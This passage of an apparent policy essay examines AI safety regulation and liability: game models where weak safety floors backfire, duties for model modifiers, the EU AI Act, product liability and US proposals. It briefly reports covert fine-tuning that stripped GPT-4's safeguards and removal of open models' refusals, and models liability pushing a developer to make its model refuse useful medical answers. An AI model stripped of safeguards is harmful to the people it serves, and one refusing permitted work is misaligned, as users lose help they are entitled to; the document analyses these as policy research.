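The constants c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the work, so the second unit costs three times as much as the first. Each firm pays for all of its own work but receives only part of the revenue.

The specialist moves last, so its choice has to be worked out first. At the margin, each unit of safety brings it (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c1(β1 − β0). These are equal when it has added (1 − δ)r / 2c1, however much the developer did, so it stops there. The developer therefore expects each unit of its own work to raise final safety by one unit, and it stops at δr / 2c0.

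If r = 2, δ = 0.5 and c0 = c1 = 1, each firm adds 0.5 without regulation, so β0 = 0.5 and β1 = 1. Each firm receives 1 in revenue, spends 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.75.

### What a floor of 0.9 does

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, a level the two firms already exceed. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.9. That costs 0.81 and brings in 0.90, so the specialist earns 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.90 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it does nothing and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

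Without the safety floor, the developer would gain nothing by leaving out safety work, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.5 and the developer would earn only 0.50. The floor commits the specialist to making up whatever the developer leaves out.

In this example, floors below 0.75 change nothing, because the developer would earn less by relying on them than it does already. Floors between 0.75 and 1 reduce safety. A floor above 1 can't reduce it, since the firms must make the product safer than before or not sell it. But with fixed revenue shares, a floor of 1.2 on the specialist alone lets the developer take all the profit. With a floor above 4, at least one firm would lose money however they divided the work, so there would be no product.

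| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | β0 | Final safety β1 | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

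If the developer must also meet a floor of 0.5, safety returns to 1 and the specialist's floor has no effect. A floor of 0.2 on the developer does not help. Raising the developer's floor to 0.6 increases safety to 1.1 and the firms' joint payoff from 1.50 to 1.59, although the developer earns slightly less than it did without regulation. If the regulator also raises the specialist's floor to 1.2, both firms earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is safer.

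Without regulation, the firms could try to reach the same result by each promising to add 0.6. But once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn 0.85 by adding 0.5 and only 0.84 by keeping its promise. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra 0.1 either. Regulation removes the option to add less, which makes the promise believable and could leave both firms better off. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

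The game includes payoffs only for the two firms. Harm to someone like the cyclist in the clinic example affects those payoffs only to the extent that customers will pay more for a product that doesn't cause accidents. The level of safety that is best for the firms could therefore be too low for everyone else.

### How general the result is

The example keeps δ at 0.5, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over it after they learn the rule. Bargaining changes the payoffs more than it changes safety. Suppose the firms choose the split that maximizes the lower of their two payoffs. With a floor of 0.9 on the specialist, the developer's share falls to 27.5% and each firm earns 0.495. Safety is still 0.9, and now both firms are worse off than without the rule.

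Another standard bargaining rule, under which the firms maximise the product of their payoffs, can avoid the problem. The firms then give the developer a share of about 20%, so it has too little to gain from doing nothing, and safety stays at 1. A floor of 0.98 would still backfire under this rule. The range of harmful floors is generally narrower when the developer's share is smaller.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game with quadratic costs, for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, some floor on the specialist just below the unregulated level of safety will backfire. They also prove that for any such δ, floors slightly above what each firm was already doing can benefit both firms.

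In a revision from June 2025, the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Safety floors can still backfire as long as both firms would invest something in each without regulation. This requires that neither safety work nor performance work makes the other too much more expensive. Floors can backfire when the regulator sets them for both firms, as with the token floor of 0.2, but not when it regulates only the developer. The proof that both firms can gain needs an extra condition, because it may fail when safety and performance strongly reinforce each other.

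### Customers, fines and costs

The proofs cover a developer with one specialist, but most developers have many customers. Suppose one model serves two identical specialists, in health and in law, with the same figures as before. Without regulation, the developer invests 1, both products reach 1.5, and the developer earns 2. If a rule sets a floor of 1.4 on the health product alone, the developer can earn 2.15 by halving its investment. The health product then falls to 1.4 and the unregulated legal product to 1.0. A weak rule in one market can therefore do more damage in another market than in its own. The effect shrinks as the number of unregulated customers grows. With ten customers and a floor on one, the developer would cut its investment by at most a tenth.

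The game also assumes penalties strict enough that no firm breaks the rule. In the original example, a specialist whose developer had done nothing could ignore the floor, add 0.5 and earn 0.25 instead of 0.09. It would comply only if it expected to pay at least 0.16 in fines. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to be 1.6, more than both firms together earned before. The rule can still backfire when enforcement is weaker. The developer can't rely on a specialist that ignores the floor, but it can invest just enough to make compliance worthwhile. If the expected fine were only 0.04, the developer could do this by investing 0.2, and safety would still be 0.9. The developer goes back to investing 0.5 only when enforcement almost disappears.

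Uncertainty about costs doesn't help much either. If the developer does nothing, the specialist may walk away because its costs are higher than expected. But to guard against costs twice as high, the developer would need to invest only about 0.23, and it would still earn 0.85. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the regulator, which has to set the floor above the level of safety that firms would reach unregulated and may have no way to measure that level. If it starts low and raises the floor gradually, as a cautious regulator might, the floor will pass through the harmful range.

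The most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single number, which implies that a specialist can make up for any work the developer leaves out. A chatbot firm can add warnings and test medical answers, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model or find weaknesses already in it. If the floor covered those weaknesses, the chatbot firm could not meet it alone, and the developer would have to keep working or lose the sale. If the floor covered only medical accuracy, the product could pass while becoming less safe in ways nobody measured, and the harm would be worse than in the game.

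A single number also can't represent a harm that comes from two parts working badly together, like the lost warning in the clinic example. Adding one firm's level of safety to the other's would not have revealed that problem.

### A model without backfiring

Competition between specialists might also change the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms bear the cost of accidents, which become less likely as anyone in the chain collects more safety data. In this model, setting a minimum safety standard for the downstream firms never reduces anyone's investment in safety.

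Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's quadratic costs and lack of downstream competition. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If the developer does less safety work, the firm has to do more and has less money left for the fee, so the developer receives less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer decides how much safety work to do after the firms have agreed on their shares. Tsoy's firms also invest until total safety reaches their own target, whatever the developer has done, so a floor below that target gives the developer no new reason to do less.

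Real contracts may fit neither model. A small chatbot firm probably pays a listed price per use, which it can't renegotiate when the developer does less safety work.

The two models agree more closely about the developer. Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in safety even without a rule, because its safety work benefits every customer and it collects only part of that benefit in fees. A minimum safety standard for the developer or a subsidy for its safety work could correct this, although a very strict standard might drive it out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. The main measure of welfare also does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents.

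Neither paper offers evidence that developers have cut their safety work in response to rules on their customers. The 2026 journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, cautions against treating its findings as empirical observations about current policy. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer also uses a hypothetical example, a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

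A proper test might compare a developer's work on medical safety before and after a country regulated health assistants, using its work on legal safety as a control, but researchers would need figures that developers have little reason to publish. The effect may also be weaker in practice, at least for the largest developers, because they sell chatbots under their own names and would harm their own products by neglecting the model. The backfiring result is a reason to ask how developers will respond before regulating only their customers, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast that safety will fall.

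### When a modifier undoes the developer's work

A rule for the developer alone can fail in the opposite way. In the game, specialists can only add safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that further training can reduce it. If β1 can be lower than β0, a minimum standard for the developer does not guarantee any level of safety in the product that reaches the public.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers firms and individuals who modify someone else's model by training it further or building tools and instructions around it. Some deliberately remove the model's safeguards, like the stranger who sold a retrained open model to fraudsters. Closed models are vulnerable too. Williams and colleagues describe one study in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions.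 In another, training on harmless data unintentionally weakened models' safeguards.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable. One analysis cited by Williams and colleagues found that most of the techniques it studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A rule that covers only models above some level of capability could therefore miss a model that reaches that level after release.

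### Whether to regulate modifiers

The main argument for regulating modifiers is that a regulator could act against someone who had made a model dangerous without going through the original developer. Honest modifiers would also learn what the law requires of them. Even if modifiers only had to register, the regulator would know who is modifying which models.

One argument against placing heavy duties on modifiers is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Few modifiers are large companies with compliance staff. Heavy duties could drive small firms out of the market or lead them to ignore the law, and there might not be enough experts to write or review all the safety cases. Williams and colleagues also point out that a modifier may lack the access or information to find the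 risks it has created. For example, a firm that trains a closed model through the developer's service cannot inspect the parameters it has changed.

Another option is to make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. The developer could test what happens when someone trains the model further, vet customers who want to do so, monitor their training data and leave a margin of safety for the changes it expects. Some developers already do part of this. But a developer can't predict every modification, and most of these controls are impractical for open models. A developer worried about penalties might also ban useful changes or keep its customers' conversations for longer than it should. And if the law restricted only the original developer, that developer could set up a subsidiary to do the prohibited training.

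Governments could instead rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Both avoid new burdens on small firms, but guidance may not reach the modifiers who most need it, and under liability law an injured person would struggle to prove which change to a model caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, along with a duty on original developers to account for modification whenever regulation covers them. They would add duties for some modifiers later if these measures prove insufficient. One reason to wait is that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because a causal link is hard to prove and news reports usually focus on how people misused a system rather than whether someone had modified the model. They think modified models probably produced some deepfakes, but do not know which. If these gaps explain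 the scarcity, waiting for evidence will work only if someone starts to collect it, and incident reports would need to record which version of a model was involved.

For the later stage, they sketch a test with three questions.

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
3. Did the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

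The test covers a modifier if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. Reasons under the third question might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. A covered modifier would have to register, and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce the risk.

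The chatbot firm's small add-on, trained on medical dialogues, would probably fall outside the test even if the rules covered the original model. The stranger who served fraudsters would fall within it if the rules covered the model he retrained. He is unlikely to register, but a regulator could penalise him for that without proving any particular fraud. Because original developers would keep their own duties, the scheme resembles setting minimum safety standards for both firms in the game, and it gives developers less opportunity to pass their work downstream than a rule for modifiers alone would.

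The test would miss a firm that weakened a model's safeguards by accident and had no reason to suspect it. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that this happens. A modest remedy would be to have original developers supply a short set of safety tests, and to require firms that retrain a covered model to run them before and after retraining. A firm that saw the score drop would know it had altered the safeguards, and the second question would apply if it released the model anyway.

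## Laws that assign duties by role

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both original developers and downstream firms, so it avoids the simplest form of the backfiring problem, in which only the downstream firm has a standard to meet. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for, which fits a context-based account, but some apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. In the United States, California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 partly because it took too little account of how AI is used, and newer proposals would again make developers liable.

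### Risk classes by use, and duties on models

The European Commission's summary of the *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, are legal but subject to heavy duties. Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and most software to almost none. The same language model could be at the lowest risk level when it writes a wedding speech and at the high-risk level when an employer uses it to rank applicants.

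Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its provider may intend it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety law already covers. Because the classification depends so much on intended use, a provider has some room to avoid duties by describing its product modestly.

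Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell the firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

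Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, defend duties at this level on least-cost-avoider grounds, because one developer can act at the source, whereas a thousand downstream firms would each have to act separately. They concede that computing power is a crude measure of danger, and that cheaper ways of training capable models may soon make compute thresholds obsolete. Still, the model rules commit the EU to the view that it makes sense to ask how dangerous a model is before asking what it is for. This view is compatible with the weak thesis but not the strong one.

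### A ban that treats makers and users differently

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and can be made without significantly modifying the system, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. A design studio that produces a forbidden image by accident is not in breach, even if the provider should have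 prevented it.

This is close to the moral position that the fraud example supported, in which the user is responsible for the purpose and the developer is responsible for foreseeable misuse that it could have prevented. The regulation also addresses the problem of missing context, because a provider whose system is meant for intimate images should build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Other providers can use refusals, filters, cleaner training data or monitoring for abuse. Their duties after someone gets around these measures depend partly on how they released the system, so the law presumably does not require a developer to fix copies of an open model that are out of its reach.

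A private user is not a deployer, so someone who uses such an app at home does not break the Act's ban on use. Prosecutors have to rely on criminal law against that person, and the regulation leaves them free to do so.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions for use, design the system so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

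Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, according to the rules reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. If the clinic's assistant were high-risk, the clinic would have to give the nurse who checks hundreds of conversations what she needs to do the job, which would offer her some protection. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* adds that employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

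A deployer can also acquire the longer list. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

1. putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
3. changing the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

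Hacker and Holweg argue that when a personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of even a few job applicants, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result by hand. This view fits the context-based account closely, because the company, not OpenAI, chose the dangerous use. It also places a heavy burden on the company for a decision that one employee might make in an afternoon.

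The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A deployer needs much the same things if safety depends on deployment.

However, an original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the personnel department with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. The exception is fair to a developer that sincerely wants to keep its product out of recruitment, but it is harder to defend if the developer knows that many customers ignore the restriction and keeps their money. A separate rule requires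 a written agreement about information, access and help when a firm deliberately builds a high-risk system on someone else's model. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from that rule, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Article 25 covers systems, which leaves some doubt about the duties of people who retrain a model. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that retrains one of the most capable models on hate speech. The resulting chatbot would not be a high-risk system, and the original developer did not retrain the model, so on a narrow reading nobody would have to assess the result. They argue from the Act's preamble that the organisation becomes the provider of the modified model.

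The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, has suggested treating a modification as substantial if it uses at least a third of the original training computation. Hacker and Holweg would also count modifications that use less computation but significantly increase the risk, since someone can disable a model's refusals with very little computation. The chatbot firm's add-on for medical dialogues would fall far below the one-third threshold, so it would count under their test only if it significantly increased the risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that official guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain were still in preparation in June.

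### What binds the clinic and its suppliers now

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline for the *AI Act*, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the delay does not affect the bans already in force or the duties on general-purpose models.

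| Duty | Who has it in the clinic example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models | Model developer | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Making clear that patients are talking to a machine | Chatbot firm | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Chatbot firm and clinic | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
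| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | Chatbot firm and clinic, if the assistant sorts emergency patients by urgency | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products under other safety laws | Chatbot firm and clinic, if the assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |

The assistant answers questions about tablets, so its class depends mainly on medical-device law. Software that its manufacturer intends to inform treatment decisions will usually count as a medical device and need an outside assessment, which would make the assistant high-risk. If the chatbot firm sold it as a source of general health information, it might not be high-risk, even though patients could ask it the same questions.

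Even in 2028, the duties may not apply to the assistant immediately. A type of system already on the market need not meet them until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model, which suppliers do often, might count as a significant change, but the chatbot firm could argue that a routine update does not. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where medical-device and other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply as well.

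For now, the Act would do little about the events that injured the cyclist. The chatbot firm had to tell patients they were using AI, but no high-risk duty yet requires it to manage the risk of a silent fallback or to describe the fallback in instructions for the clinic. The developer does have a duty to explain its model's limitations, which might have helped if the developer knew that the generic model puts warnings last.

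Whatever the date, the Act is poorly suited to an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because it generally excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market. Agents also fit its division of roles badly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that lawmakers assumed systems would have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once deployed. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm, such as a bank, primarily responsible for what its agents do, while giving its suppliers duties in line with their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

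### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU, such as the cyclist, relies on national law for compensation, because fines under the AI Act do not go to victims. That law includes the national rules implementing the revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules from 1985.

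The manufacturer is whoever makes a product or sells it under their own name. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available can be liable too, unless the defect lies in a part they did not change. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's test for substantial modification should apply here, so that a firm that becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer.

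In the clinic example, the chatbot firm is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the model developer could be liable if the model itself was defective. The clinic would be a manufacturer only if it had put its own name on the assistant or substantially modified it. The cyclist could bring a claim without having dealt with either company.

Liability under the directive is strict, but the cyclist would still have to show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A sixty-word limit on answers is therefore probably not a defect in an app that suggests films, but it may be one in an app that gives warnings about medicines.

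Outsiders have difficulty proving that software is defective, so the directive shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the record of which model answered the patient. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, so until 2028 the cyclist cannot rely on a breach of them to establish a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

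If both companies are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the cyclist, though they can agree between themselves who finally pays.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the chatbot firm had built its assistant on a model released by volunteers, the volunteers would owe the cyclist nothing under the directive, but the firm would be liable for defects in their model as part of its own product. This division seems reasonable, because the firm can test the model or choose another one, and it earns money from selling the product. A company that supplies open software in exchange for money, or for personal data that it uses commercially, may not qualify for the exemption.

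The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. A fraud victim who has lost only money cannot use it, nor can a job applicant who suffered discrimination by an AI system. The cyclist's injury qualifies, but the chatbot firm might argue that the fault lay in information, which the directive does not treat as a product in itself. She would do better to argue that the fallback and the word limit were faults in how the software worked.

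### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who must prove fault to win a claim, including many whom product liability does not cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg suspect the withdrawal was a hasty attempt to simplify the rules, and they think it leaves a significant gap, particularly in enforcement.

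National law still applies to these claims and differs from country to country. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act when deciding how much care a company should have taken, and argue that in some countries a breach of the Act could itself support a claim for damages. If so, the Act's division of roles will influence who pays damages as well as whom regulators can fine. An applicant screened by the personnel department might then sue the company for neglecting a provider's duties, once those duties apply.

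### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

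Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that its standards did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large enough model performed them. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security.

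The objection about deployment applies the context-based account to legislation, and it would be persuasive against a law on biased hiring or bad medical advice. It is less persuasive against SB 1047, which was about rare catastrophes. For those risks, a developer has to know what its model can do before it can judge which deployments are high-risk. The warning about smaller models is a better criticism, but it is an argument for measuring capabilities directly instead of using cost as a substitute.

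In 2025, after SB 1047 had failed, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Compared with SB 1047, it focuses more on what developers disclose and less on how courts should judge their care. Like SB 1047, it covers models regardless of how they are used.

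### Two American proposals from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a template bill for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It has no legal force unless a state legislature enacts it.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could avoid being treated as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Substantial alterations would not include routine retraining or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. This could leave the developer of an open model liable when someone else removes the model's refusals,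 since developers know that people do this.

Under the bill, if a model was defective, every developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. Courts would then divide the loss according to each party's contribution to the harm and the defect, its access to information and how close its actions were to the harm. The definition of a deployer is broad enough to include anyone who uses a model, even for themselves. The clinic's patient would probably still not be liable, because liability is limited to people who helped to shape the model or its deployment, but better drafting would make this clear.

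The institute's main complaint is that developers routinely make their business customers accept liability for harms those customers have little ability to test for or prevent. The bill would void any contract clause that requires another firm to cover a developer's liability under the bill. This would stop the model developer from passing its liability to the chatbot firm. But unless the chatbot firm also counted as a developer, the bill might not stop it from passing its own liability to the clinic, even though the clinic may be no better able to inspect the software than the firm is to inspect the model.

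The bill applies to models based on their capabilities, which departs somewhat from a context-based account. But context still matters when a court decides whether a model was defective, because the court must consider foreseeable uses, testing in high-risk fields and whether the people operating the model could realistically have intervened.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents and other harms. User liability fits the case of a bank that switches off an agent's safeguards. Criminal liability would need a careful definition of fault, or it could punish a security team for an attack that neither the team nor the developer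 could have foreseen. No law has resulted yet, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Settling liability by contract

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would give contracts a much larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that American software companies have mostly escaped tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, by selling software "as is" under contracts that disclaim it. He doubts that this protection will last for AI. Judges created much of modern product liability without legislation and could extend it to AI in the same way, so simply defending the status quo is the riskiest course for developers.

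Ball considers two compromises that would protect companies that met certain requirements, one using a central regulator and the other using industry standards. He also has a more novel idea, which is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The terms would depend on the risk, so a developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of a florist's losses but much less of a hospital's. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. In return, participating companies would get protection from tort claims. Ball does not think such contracts could deal with catastrophes, for which he suggests collective insurance or technical standards.

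The proposal suits a context-based account in some ways, because a contract can reflect a particular use far more precisely than a statute can. It would also give business customers a definite promise of payment instead of the lottery of a lawsuit. (Ball is mistaken, though, in saying that Europe's new liability rules for software do not apply to AI, since the Product Liability Directive covers it.)

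Commenters on Hyperdimensional objected that the proposal misses the hardest case, in which a careless developer injures someone it has no contract with. If the developer does not pay, the injured person bears the loss, and that is as much a policy choice as making the developer pay. The developer could have spent more on safety, while a bystander usually could not have prevented the injury. Another commenter accepted contracts for harm to users but thought they could not handle harm to third parties that the user could not foresee, or misuse by someone who could not pay.

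Ball replied that safety advocates focus almost entirely on third parties, that contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and that contract and tort can work together. He also cited research casting doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful about extreme risks. That doubt is fair, but an injured person needs compensation even if the threat of lawsuits changes nobody's behaviour.

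Contracts can include payments to outsiders, but the parties have little reason to offer them. Suppose a precaution costs $10 per customer and prevents $4 of expected harm to the customer and $30 of harm to bystanders. With a shield against tort claims, the developer and the customer are together $6 better off without the precaution, even though it would produce a net benefit of $24 when bystanders are counted. If either had to compensate bystanders, they would have a reason to take the precaution and could use their contract to decide who paid for it.

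Lawmakers could instead require every contract to provide for bystanders, much as they require drivers to carry insurance, and Ball's minimum terms allow this. But the cyclist's protection would then come from the law, and the contract would only deliver it. If the required payments were too low, the shield would leave her worse off than an ordinary negligence claim would, under terms she never saw and could not refuse.

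## Court cases about harm from AI systems

If the cyclist sued the chatbot firm for negligence, she could probably establish a duty of care and an injury easily, because a firm that advises patients about medicines can foresee that bad advice may hurt other people on the road. To prove that the firm breached its duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, she would need evidence about how it tested the fallback and the word limit.

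To prove causation, she would also have to show that she would probably have escaped injury if the firm had taken care, and that the link between the carelessness and the injury is close enough to support liability. The patient's decision to drive came between the firm's mistake and the collision, but it doesn't break the chain of causation, because a drowsiness warning is meant to stop people from driving.

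A deliberate crime is more likely to break the chain of causation, and courts once usually treated the criminal as the only legal cause of the harm that followed. American courts now generally ask whether the risk of that kind of crime was what made the earlier conduct careless. If a warehouse leaves its doors unlocked overnight and thieves take a customer's goods, the warehouse can be liable, since preventing theft is the reason for locking the doors. A developer that ignores a year of complaints about accounts impersonating forty banks is in much the same position.

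A judge can also end a case earlier by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. For example, American courts have held that car dealers don't have to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some customers will drive badly. Without such rulings, a jury might have to review ordinary sales whenever a buyer misbehaved.

### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main liability rule for companies that develop general-purpose models. Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have preferred a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies already, because no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

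Negligence also covers more situations. Product liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution, whereas a company can be negligent in how it uses a model internally, protects it from thieves, releases it for free or chooses who gets access. Hugging Face could therefore try a negligence claim against OpenAI over the July break-in, although OpenAI had sold nothing. (California's suit over the same incident relies on other laws.)

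Ramakrishnan's main argument is about benefits that developers don't get paid for. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe compensation for the theft, even though the model only taught programming. If a university carelessly retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases, the original developer would also have to pay for the wrong diagnoses, even if it had no reason to doubt the university.

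Suppose that the average answer to a question about medicine doses is worth $10, of which the developer earns $1, and causes $3 of harm. Society gains $7 per answer on average. But a strictly liable developer loses $2 per answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it can answer and keep its $1, because answering is reasonable. If the average harm were $12, answering would be unreasonable, and the threat of negligence liability would lead the developer to refuse.

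Defenders of strict liability could reply that the government should subsidise useful AI and make developers pay for all the harm it does. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about each answer. A developer with a large grant would still lose $2 every time its model answered the question about doses. A subsidy for particular answers could work in principle, but officials would have to know which answers were beneficial.

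This is a good reply about incentives, but anyone injured by a reasonable answer would still bear the loss alone. That seems especially hard on third parties, who may have received none of the $10. Ramakrishnan acknowledges focusing on preventing harm and preserving benefits, not on fairness between the injured person and the company. A compensation fund like the one for vaccines could cover some of these losses without changing which answers developers let their models give.

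Some scholars would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would still be needed for all other, more ordinary injuries, and doubts that courts would accept the proposal. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

### Where negligence falls short

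Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way. In such cases, even a careless developer would often owe no damages. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would allow more claims without treating the machine as a legal person.

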